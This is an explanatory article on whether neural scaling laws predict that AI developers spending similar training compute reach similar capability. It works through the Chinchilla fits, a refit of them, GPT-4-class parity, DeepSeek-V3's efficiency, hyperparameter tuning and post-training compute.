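# Scaling laws as a prediction that equal compute yields equal capability

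## Scaling laws and the argument from equal compute

A scaling law is a fitted equation that relates a large language model's prediction error to the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on, or the amount of computation used to train it. The error falls along a smooth curve as these grow together. Researchers at OpenAI fitted the best-known early curves in 2020, and a team at DeepMind revised them two years later. Developers now use such equations to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat.

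The equations also seem to predict how competitors' models will compare. If several companies train on similar text with about the same amount of computation, and one curve holds for all of them, their models should have about the same error and, if error governs what a model can do, about the same abilities. Something like this happened in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 was unmatched for most of a year after its release in March 2023, and then models from half a dozen other developers more or less caught up with it. Equal compute on the same curve would explain why the models reached similar abilities.

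### Tokens, loss, compute and scores

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The OpenAI paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and text that averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a large amount of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the model) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and answer in a way people like, but the original scaling laws describe only pretraining.

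Loss measures a model's error in predicting text. It is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats per token, and lower is better. A model that guessed evenly among 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

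Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues count about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI training, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 36 times as much, but labels this estimate low-precision.

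To measure what a model can do, developers use separate tests called benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A common one in this literature is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Random guessing earns 25%, and human experts average about 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

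### The form of the law

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from fewer than a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, on as many as 23 billion tokens. Most were Transformers, the neural-network design that GPT-4 also uses. Loss fell as a power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were not in short supply. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%.

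They saw no bend in the trend, but they reasoned that one must come, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Later the same year Tom Henighan and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant, in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), to models of images, video, images paired with text, and mathematical problems. The usual form since then is

L(C) = E + k / Cᵅ

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *k* and *α* are positive numbers that the researcher fits to the data. *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the developer spent. Henighan and colleagues connect it with the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model. The second part, *k*/*Cᵅ*, is the reducible loss, which shrinks towards nothing as compute grows.

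In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 models to find how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, a little over three. Their equation splits the reducible loss into one term for model size and one for tokens. For runs that divide the budget in the best way, called compute-optimal, the two terms combine into the single power of compute above.

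DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, then used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters, on more than four times as many tokens. The mix of data was nearly the same, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%. Part of the gap may have other causes, since Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokeniser. Still, we can expect equal compute to give equal loss only if both developers use it well.

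The most impressive use of the law was to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training set. OpenAI fitted the equation, including its floor, to small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and extrapolated. The team did this shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at its partial results, and the prediction was accurate.

### The argument

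With these terms the argument takes four premises.

1. Loss follows one law in training compute and data, and the law is the same whoever trains the model.
2. The rival developers spent similar amounts of training compute.
3. They trained on similar data.
4. Models with equal loss have equal capability.

Therefore the rivals' models should be about equally capable, a state that goes by the name of parity.

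The argument requires only similar inputs because the curve is so shallow. A developer who uses half as much compute as a rival gets only a slightly higher loss. But a slight difference in loss may not mean a slight difference in ability. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance between the loss and its floor is more meaningful, and that even a small decrease in that distance might bring a significant gain in quality. They also left open whether further reductions in loss would improve performance on useful tasks at all.

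Later research offers a partial answer. *LLMs on the Line*, a 2025 paper, reports that models with similar loss on the same pretraining data have similar losses on many downstream tasks, almost regardless of architecture or training settings. This relation changes when the pretraining data changes. The argument therefore depends on similar data at two steps, first for developers to reach the same loss and then for the same loss to mean the same abilities.

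The argument also leaves out what happens after pretraining. This was a fair simplification for GPT-4. OpenAI found that the model's exam results seemed to come mainly from pretraining, and that its average performance on multiple-choice questions was the same before and after training on human feedback. The simplification became worse in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, which uses a good deal of extra computation to work through a problem before it answers. Two such models with the same pretraining could differ a lot in capability.

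### One laboratory's curve

The first premise assumes that different teams' models follow the same scaling curve, which the published laws do not show. Each law comes from one team that trained a family of models by one recipe, meaning one broad choice of architecture, data, tokeniser and training settings, and fitted a curve to the results. Kaplan and colleagues trained on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Hoffmann and colleagues worked within DeepMind's own setup, and OpenAI fitted its GPT-4 forecast to models "trained using the same methodology". Such a curve predicts what the same team will get with more compute, but it may not hold for another team with its own recipe.

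Even "the same curve" is somewhat hard to define. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the constants in their equations depend on the vocabulary and how the text is split into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning. A different tokeniser rescales the loss, so two laboratories that both report 2 nats per token may have models of different quality.

The two most influential scaling laws disagreed about how to divide a compute budget. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) review work that traced the disagreement to choices such as how to count parameters and how carefully to tune the training settings for each size of model. In their own experiments, on models of 4 million to 268 million parameters, tuning mattered most. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 they could fit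 it accurately. A scaling law therefore describes the best that a team can do at each size after a thorough search, and a team that searches less well will have a higher loss than the law predicts.

Some of the evidence supports the premise. Lourie and colleagues found that tuning matters less as models grow. The share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. If the trend continues up to frontier models, which are more than a thousand times larger, differences in tuning between big laboratories may matter little. Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of a network has little effect on its loss at a given size, with one very shallow, wide model coming within 3% of the loss of a deep, narrow one. However, loss falls so slowly with compute that closing a 3% gap takes about 1.8 times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues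 repeated part of their analysis on a different set of web text and on program code, and again found that model size and training tokens should grow together.

These checks support the form of the law more than its constants. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, presents the scaling law as "a local empirical model" rather than a universal theorem, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Most likely, every competent laboratory has a curve of the same general shape, but some laboratories' curves lie lower than others. Equal compute then gives equal loss only if the recipes are about equally good, an assumption about the industry that has to be checked separately. Researchers often include recipe quality in effective compute, which is a developer's training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods and data.

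### Who has made the argument

Nobody seems to have set out the argument in four premises, but several people have come close. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his February 2025 blog post *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He named the main resources as training compute, data and the compute used to run the model. Taken literally, this means that two companies with the same resources get equally intelligent models, and that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of intelligence.

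The logarithm is a reasonable approximation of the scaling law. When *α* is as small as 0.05, a power of compute is almost a straight line against the logarithm of compute: a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.891 under the power law and by 0.885 under the straight line. So if intelligence rose in proportion to the fall in loss, Altman's rule would follow over a moderate range of compute. That assumption is a strong version of the fourth premise, and the post offers no evidence for it beyond the accuracy of the scaling laws. Altman was explaining why he expected investment in AI to keep growing, not comparing OpenAI with its rivals. His claim also extends beyond pretraining, because it includes the compute used to run a model.

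James Betker had spent almost a year at OpenAI training image generators and other models when he wrote *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, a short post of 10 June 2023. He had noticed that his training runs produced very similar results. Given the same dataset, enough parameters and enough training time, he wrote, pretty much every model "converges to the same point", whatever its architecture or settings. Image generators of quite different designs produced the same images. He described compute as a means of getting a model to approximate its dataset.

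Betker is reporting his experience of training many models. He gives no measurements, and his concrete examples are images. His claim fits the later finding in *LLMs on the Line* that data affects the relationship between loss and performance. But it supports parity only if the companies' data are alike, and his closing remark, that the names ChatGPT, Bard and Claude refer to datasets, suggests they are not. On that view, rivals with different data should have different models however much compute they use.

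Ethan Mollick applied the idea directly to competing companies in *Scaling* (2024), a September post on his newsletter One Useful Thing. He attributed the similar intelligence of five leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, to their being within an order of magnitude of each other in scale. His rule of thumb was that a much more capable model takes about ten times the data and compute, so models separated by less than that are in the same class. Mollick warned that he was simplifying a good deal, and he did not discuss whether the five companies used similar data or equally good methods.

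### The models that caught up with GPT-4

By 8 March 2024, when Willison (2024) wrote *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, four companies had each released a model within four weeks that he judged to be "benchmarking near or even above GPT-4": Google's Gemini 1.5 (15 February), Mistral's Mistral Large (26 February), Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (4 March) and Inflection's Inflection-2.5 (7 March). He thought Mistral Large was perhaps a little short of GPT-4, and noted that, as far as he knew, none of the four companies had been open about its training data. A version of the Chinese model GLM-4, which Epoch AI dates to 18 June, came close to the leaders by one description. In July Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models on some measures, according to *The State of the Art Is Open*. One explanation for these similar results is that the models had reached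 a ceiling, beyond which more compute of the same kind brings little improvement. Gary Marcus took this view in April 2024 in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, when he counted five to seven models on a par with GPT-4 and none decisively ahead. The argument from equal compute supports another explanation, that the models performed similarly because they were trained with similar inputs. The main evidence for it is in Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up*, from early 2025: until xAI's Grok 3, every frontier model available since GPT-4 had used a similar amount of training compute or less.

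## How large a gap in loss the equations predict

Two companies described as having similar compute may differ by a factor of two or five. The resulting gap in loss depends on how steep the curve of loss against compute is at the scale of GPT-4. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published are enough to estimate it.

### The two-term equation

Hoffmann and colleagues express the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

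where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the floor. The second term is there because even a perfectly trained Transformer with *N* parameters predicts text less well than an ideal model would. The third is there because the model takes only a limited number of training steps on a limited sample of text. Theoretical results for simpler cases had suggested exponents of about one half, so the fitted loss falls more slowly than the theory might lead one to hope.

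Training compute ties the two quantities together, since C ≈ 6ND. For a fixed budget *C*, a developer who chooses *N* has also chosen D = C/(6N), and the reducible loss depends on *N* alone:

A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger model shrinks the first term but leaves fewer tokens, which raises the second. The sum is lowest where its derivative with respect to *N* is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

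Substituting C/(6N) for *D* again and solving for *N* shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The best number of tokens then grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If we put the first of these into A/N^α, we find that the term falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The other term falls at exactly the same rate. The two therefore combine into a single power of compute:

L = E + k/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β)

This is the one-term law of the previous section, with the exponent on compute written as γ because α is now the exponent on model size. The published constants give γ = 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. This is roughly half of α or β because the developer has to split any extra compute between parameters and tokens.

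### Loss at GPT-4's scale

Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The equations predict the lowest loss for that much compute at about 160 billion parameters and 21 trillion training tokens. The model-size term is 0.063 and the data term is 0.077, which add up to a reducible loss of 0.140. The total loss is 1.83 nats per token.

Doubling the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.154), or 0.90, and so lowers the loss by 0.014. Five times the compute lowers it by 0.031, and ten times by 0.042. Under this equation, unlimited compute would lower the loss by at most 0.140.

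These gaps are much smaller than the older law predicts. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of only 0.05, but their equation had no floor, so the exponent applied to the whole loss and doubling compute cut it by 3.4%. Here the larger exponent applies only to the 0.140 of loss above the floor, so doubling compute cuts the total loss by less than 0.8%.

### The corrected fit

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a chart in the original paper, where each dot's position gave a model's size and training compute and its colour gave the loss. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs and set aside five of them as outliers. The published equation fitted these points badly for two reasons. The original team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion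 tokens. Their fitting software had also stopped before it found the best constants, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed.

The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Its optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla, even though the optimum under their own fitted equation was about 70.

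The table repeats the calculation at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the published constants, the original team's unrounded values (E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849) and the refit. The last three columns show how much the loss falls when compute rises by the given factor. All losses are in nats per token.

| Constants | γ | Loss | Reducible loss | 2× compute | 5× compute | 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
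| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.154 | 1.830 | 0.140 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| The same, unrounded | 0.155 | 1.823 | 0.130 | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.039 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 1.901 | 0.084 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.028 |

The refit predicts a total loss 0.07 higher than the published constants do, a larger difference than either fit predicts from a tenfold change in compute. Neither equation is therefore much use for predicting a particular model's absolute loss at this scale. The two fits agree better on the gaps between models, because models on the same curve share the same floor, and an error in the floor cancels when we subtract one loss from another. Both predict that doubling compute lowers the loss by 0.010 to 0.014.

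### Far beyond the fitted runs

All these figures extrapolate a long way. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A run at the top of both ranges would have taken only about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a four-hundredth of the budget in the example, and their comparisons of model sizes at a fixed budget stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. They had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and none at intermediate scales. They also saw a slight bend in the relation between compute and the best model size, which their equation leaves out.

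The runs also came from one laboratory, on text mixtures it had assembled. Every model was dense, meaning it used all its parameters on every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so C ≈ 6ND does not hold for them if *N* counts every parameter.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from the literature, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and runs from Meta's Llama 3 project. They fitted the two-term equation to each set in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When the fits were extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in each set, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arose because the standard fitting method did not always find the best constants. But in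 a synthetic example, even two fits within 1% of the best possible one differed by a factor of about 75.

Fits that differ by these factors in compute can still be close in loss, because the curve is flat. On the refit at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 14 times the compute lowers the loss by only 0.03, and 146 times lowers it by 0.05. The disagreement therefore matters less for predicting whether rivals will have similar losses, but it is still a problem for inferring a rival's compute from its loss.

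Shorter extrapolations also have errors large enough to matter here. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law fitted to the reconstructed Chinchilla runs of up to 4 billion parameters predicted the loss of the larger runs with an average error of 1.34%. At a loss of 1.83, this would be about 0.025 nats, which is the gap the published constants predict for a three- or fourfold difference in compute. A more flexible curve cut the error to 0.79%. So we can use the equation to predict that a gap should be small, but not to reliably distinguish a twofold difference in compute from a fourfold one.

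### What the GPT-4 forecast tested

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is the best evidence that a scaling law can hold over a long extrapolation. The forecast covered at least a 10,000-fold difference in compute, much more than the 300-fold difference over which Mlodozeniec and Frei got such varied answers. A run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to tune much, so OpenAI built training methods meant to behave predictably at every scale and used the forecast to check whether they did. It forecast loss because loss is less noisy than other measures.

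The small runs used the same methodology as GPT-4, so the forecast shows only that one laboratory can extend its own curve, in this case by four orders of magnitude. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and dataset, so outsiders cannot place the model on any other team's curve. It described the forecast as highly accurate but gave no figure for the error. On a curve as flat as those in the table, an error too small to notice on a chart could equal the effect of doubling the compute.

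An open experiment gives a similar result at smaller scale. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public collections of web text. They used small runs to predict the loss of two models that took about 300 times as much compute. All the models followed one broad recipe, so this too is a test within a single team's methods.

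These experiments don't settle whether different laboratories' curves have the same slope. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that they do, because the exponents come from general features of how Transformers learn, while the coefficients, which set the height of the curve, depend on the data and the details of the architecture. The theory gives an exponent of one third for both model size and tokens, and therefore one sixth (0.167) for compute. That lies between the original team's values in the table, about 0.155, and the refit's 0.178. The theory fits the reconstructed Chinchilla losses and those of Farseer, a family of models from a different team. Liu and Gore present it as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and the rival view is that the exponents depend on the data. If the hypothesis is right, laboratories differ mainly in *k* and perhaps in the floor, and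 their curves fall at the same rate.

### What a flat curve means for rivals

The law predicts almost the same loss for developers whose compute differs several-fold. At GPT-4's scale, five times the compute raises the typical probability that a model gives to the right token from 16.0% to 16.5% with the published constants, and from 14.9% to 15.3% with the refit. For loss, the second premise of the argument is therefore easy to satisfy, because rivals' compute budgets only need to be within a factor of perhaps five of each other. Whether the gap in task scores is also small is a separate question.

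The same flatness makes the first premise much harder to satisfy, because matching a small improvement from any other source takes a large increase in compute. Suppose a laboratory finds better data or a better training method that cuts its loss on the same test text by 1%, with no extra compute. To match that through compute alone, a rival would need about 2.5 times as much under the published constants and 4.3 times under the refit. For a 2% cut, it would need 7 and 30 times as much, respectively. The two fits differ so widely because the refit leaves less reducible loss for compute to remove, so each further reduction takes more compute. If the better recipe instead lowers *k* by 10% and leaves the floor unchanged, the fits agree much better, and the improvement is equivalent to using 1.8 to 2 times the compute.

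One such choice is how to split the budget between parameters and tokens. Developers often train a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model costs less to run. Gadre and colleagues call this over-training, and found that it leaves the exponent about the same but shifts the whole curve. On the refit at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a model a quarter of the compute-optimal size, trained on four times the tokens, has a loss about 0.010 higher, which is nearly as much as halving the compute would add. Two companies with identical budgets could differ by this much only because one expects more users and so trains a smaller model.

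Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute, but on a test set of ordinary web pages Chinchilla's loss was 3.5% lower, at 0.667 bits per byte of text against 0.691. At that scale, the refit predicts that ten times the compute would lower the loss by 2.7%, and the published constants predict 3.7%. So a better split of the compute budget, helped by a better optimiser and a few smaller changes, lowered the loss on this test roughly as much as ten times the compute would have. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained more of the test text, which would exaggerate the gap. Even if such overlap caused half the gap, the other half would still match the gain from about three times the compute.

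## What counts as equal compute

Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same training compute but performed quite differently, so the premise that rivals use similar amounts of compute must be stated more precisely. Equal compute can mean equal FLOP, where two training runs perform the same number of operations. It can also mean equal effective compute, where those operations are equally productive because both developers have equally good methods and data. Equal total compute also counts the operations used after pretraining and those the finished model uses for each answer. FLOP is the easiest for outsiders to estimate, but the argument that rivals will reach equal capability depends on equal effective compute and, for the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024, on equal total compute as well.

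### The same FLOP, spent differently

The rule C ≈ 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal and put Gopher's at 5.76 × 10²³. A difference of a sixth or less matters very little because the scaling curve is so flat.

The split of compute between parameters and training tokens mattered much more. Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter, and Chinchilla on 20. By one of the team's own fits, a model of Gopher's size would have suited 17 times as much training compute.

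Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% on BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks. Its lead was small or absent on some tests of common sense, including one about everyday physical reasoning on which the two models tied. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that mark more than a year early with a score of 67.6%.

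We can use the fitted equations to convert this gap into effective compute. With the constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the reducible loss is 0.182 for Gopher and 0.157 for Chinchilla. A developer on the compute-optimal curve would need about 2.3 times the compute to get from Gopher's loss to Chinchilla's, or 3.8 times with the published constants. So on paper, DeepMind got two to four times the effective compute from nearly the same FLOP, before counting the better optimiser.

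### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the opposite case because it matched its rivals with far fewer FLOP. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That widely quoted figure covers only the final run, not earlier research and trial runs.

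DeepSeek reported chip hours but not FLOP. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by applying the 6ND rule to the 37 billion active parameters. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ from general formulas, which also predict 2.5 million chip hours, close to the number DeepSeek reported. Both estimates use model dimensions that DeepSeek published, so their agreement shows that the company's account is consistent but does not confirm it.

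The chip hours set an upper limit on DeepSeek's compute. Epoch AI assumes that an H800 can perform 1.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At that speed, all 2.664 million hours of pretraining would have produced a total of 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still below the estimate for GPT-4. Real runs fall far short of that speed. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek's utilisation at about 23%, because chips that hold different experts spend much of their time exchanging data. DeepSeek could therefore have used as much compute as OpenAI only if it understated its hours, and Epoch AI found no evidence of that.

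DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, two points above GPT-4, with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute. This comparison favors DeepSeek because GPT-4 was 21 months older and methods had improved across the field. Llama 3.1 405B is a fairer comparison because Meta released it only five months before DeepSeek-V3. Willison notes in *DeepSeek v3* that Meta used 30.84 million chip hours, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) judges Llama's performance comparable to DeepSeek-V3's or worse, and adds that Meta had better chips.

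Meta and DeepSeek trained on almost the same number of tokens, about 15 trillion each. DeepSeek-V3 took less compute almost entirely because it does less arithmetic per token, using 37 billion parameters for each one while Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion. DeepSeek-V3 also uses a compressed form of attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to relate tokens to one another. Epoch AI thinks such methods explain most of the difference, and suspects that better data helped too.

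DeepSeek says its model is comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also reports that it trailed both on English factual questions and was slightly behind Claude on engineering tasks. The model still came close to its rivals with perhaps a tenth of the FLOP, so similar scores are poor evidence that developers used similar amounts of compute.

### How similar the GPT-4-class runs were

Few developers publish a FLOP figure, so most of the evidence for the second premise is outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) includes a figure for OpenAI's o1 that it calls speculative, and other figures are based on what developers disclosed about model size and tokens.

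| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimate, low precision |
| Gemini Ultra | above 10²⁵ | Epoch AI lists it as known to exceed this |
| Inflection-2 | above 10²⁵ | Epoch AI lists it as known to exceed this |
| GPT-4o | about 4 × 10²⁵ | Implied by the speculative figure for o1, if OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o |
| Llama 3.1 405B | about 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 6ND, from the disclosed size and tokens |
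| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3 × 10²⁴ | Outside estimates, from the disclosed size and tokens |

Apart from DeepSeek-V3, the models with a specific figure are within a factor of two of each other, close enough for the premise of equal compute to hold for raw FLOP. But three models are a small sample, and two of the three figures depend on guesses about OpenAI, which disclosed neither figure. Training at GPT-4's scale did become common. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but that category has no upper limit. It includes xAI's Grok 3, which the online table *Compute-intensive models* puts at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times GPT-4's compute.

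The way researchers find large models may also make compute and scores look more closely linked than they are. To identify large training runs by lesser-known companies, Epoch AI looked for benchmark scores at least as good as those of the weakest model known to have passed 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a sensible way to search, but it would miss a company that used as much compute as OpenAI and got a poor model.

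### Measuring effective compute

DeepSeek had less compute but probably about the same effective compute, which might save the second premise. Whether this defense is useful depends on how we measure effectiveness. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* uses the term "learning efficiency" for a model's performance relative to the compute that went into it. If we infer DeepSeek's efficiency from its scores in this way, equal effective compute means equal capability by definition, so the argument for parity would be true but we could not use it to predict capability.

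To avoid circularity, a researcher has to measure efficiency without comparing the rivals' finished models. The usual method is to train otherwise identical models with and without a new technique and see how much less compute the better one needs to reach the same loss. Gopher and Chinchilla come close to such an experiment. DeepSeek's earlier DeepSeek-V2 paper reports tests in which the company's attention design beat two common alternatives, though Epoch AI is unsure how far to trust them. Such tests measure one change inside one laboratory, but the premise requires comparing Meta's whole recipe with DeepSeek's. For that, researchers have to rely on regressions across many developers' models.

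### How laboratories with less compute catch up

Recipes may not stay different for long, because laboratories learn from each other. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether this is enough for companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute to keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company with less compute can invent better methods than the leaders, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps that company more than it helps the leaders, because a tenfold gap remains tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

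Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies can out-invent richer ones. Scarcity may push poorer companies to take risks on ideas that save compute, such as DeepSeek's attention design. But testing ideas also takes compute, and AI companies use most of the compute they buy for experiments. Richer companies also pay more, with junior research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic around twice those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living.

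Laboratories can copy each other's methods quickly. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But a company that learns a rival's method on the day of its release still has to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the richer company can copy too.

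Epoch AI finds the third route, training on a stronger model's outputs, the most convincing because leaders cannot use it to get past their own best models. Epoch AI guesses that this can cut the compute a follower needs several times over, though probably not tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy. One of its data points is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Its developers also made other changes, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on the effect of using other models' outputs.

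Epoch AI was asking about companies far behind, but its account also applies to companies that are roughly level. The argument for parity needs these companies to copy one another's methods. When methods spread quickly between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, their scaling curves stay at about the same height, so similar FLOP means similar effective compute. The argument is weaker for companies that don't keep up. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's software was about six months behind that of the best American laboratories, yet Meta needed far more compute than DeepSeek for a comparable model. So even among well-funded developers in 2024, training methods could differ enough to offset a large difference in FLOP.

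### Whether tuning matters less in large runs

Laboratories could also get different results because some tune their training settings better, but Lourie and colleagues found that good settings become more common as models grow. They drew settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the parameters) at random from wide ranges, and counted them as good if the loss came within 0.1 bits per character of the best. At the rates they found, a team choosing at random would need about 37 attempts for a 95% chance of finding good settings for a model with 4 million parameters, and nine or ten for one with 134 million.

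They explain this by the shape of the loss around its best point. A small model has several settings that each need to be right, but as models grow, the number that effectively matters falls towards one. This favours parity because frontier runs are too expensive to tune by trial and error. Even a model with one billion parameters takes as much compute to train as 65,536 models with 4 million. If good settings become common with scale, a laboratory can find them on small models, transfer them with slight adjustments, and expect its single large run to come close to the best loss its recipe allows. A rival with a less skilled tuning team would also come close.

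The measurements stop far below the frontier. Training a 134-million-parameter model in these experiments took about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly six million times less than the estimate for GPT-4. The trend also depended on the arrangement of the Transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. It was clear for the now standard arrangement and only slight for an older one.

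The threshold of 0.1 bits per character is also wide. At about four characters per token, it is roughly 0.28 nats per token, some 20 times the gap that the published equation predicts from doubling compute at GPT-4's scale. It is also larger than all the reducible loss that either fit leaves at that scale. The experiment therefore shows that badly tuned runs become rarer as models grow, but it can't show whether two well-tuned frontier runs agree to within a hundredth of a nat. Easier tuning also wouldn't remove architectural differences like those between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama.

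### Compute outside pretraining

Most of the models in the table used nearly all their training compute for pretraining. In 2025, Epoch AI and policy specialists from Google DeepMind estimated that pretraining made up 90–99% of total training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. DeepSeek-V3 fits this range. Pretraining took 96% of its 2.788 million chip hours, and training it to be a useful assistant took 5,000.

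But those 5,000 hours do not include all the compute used to develop the model. DeepSeek used its own R1 reasoning models to train DeepSeek-V3 to reproduce some of their behavior, and the total excludes the compute behind those models. The 2025 article argues that omissions like this make pretraining compute a steadily worse proxy for capability. In distillation, where a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, the small model's compute total usually excludes the larger model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. Generating synthetic training text can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, it took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, and Epoch AI's own estimates of training compute exclude it.

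Post-training now has the largest effect. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 by giving GPT-4o extra reasoning training, which used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. The high-effort version of o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Part of that gain comes from the extra compute o1 uses to work through each question at length before answering.

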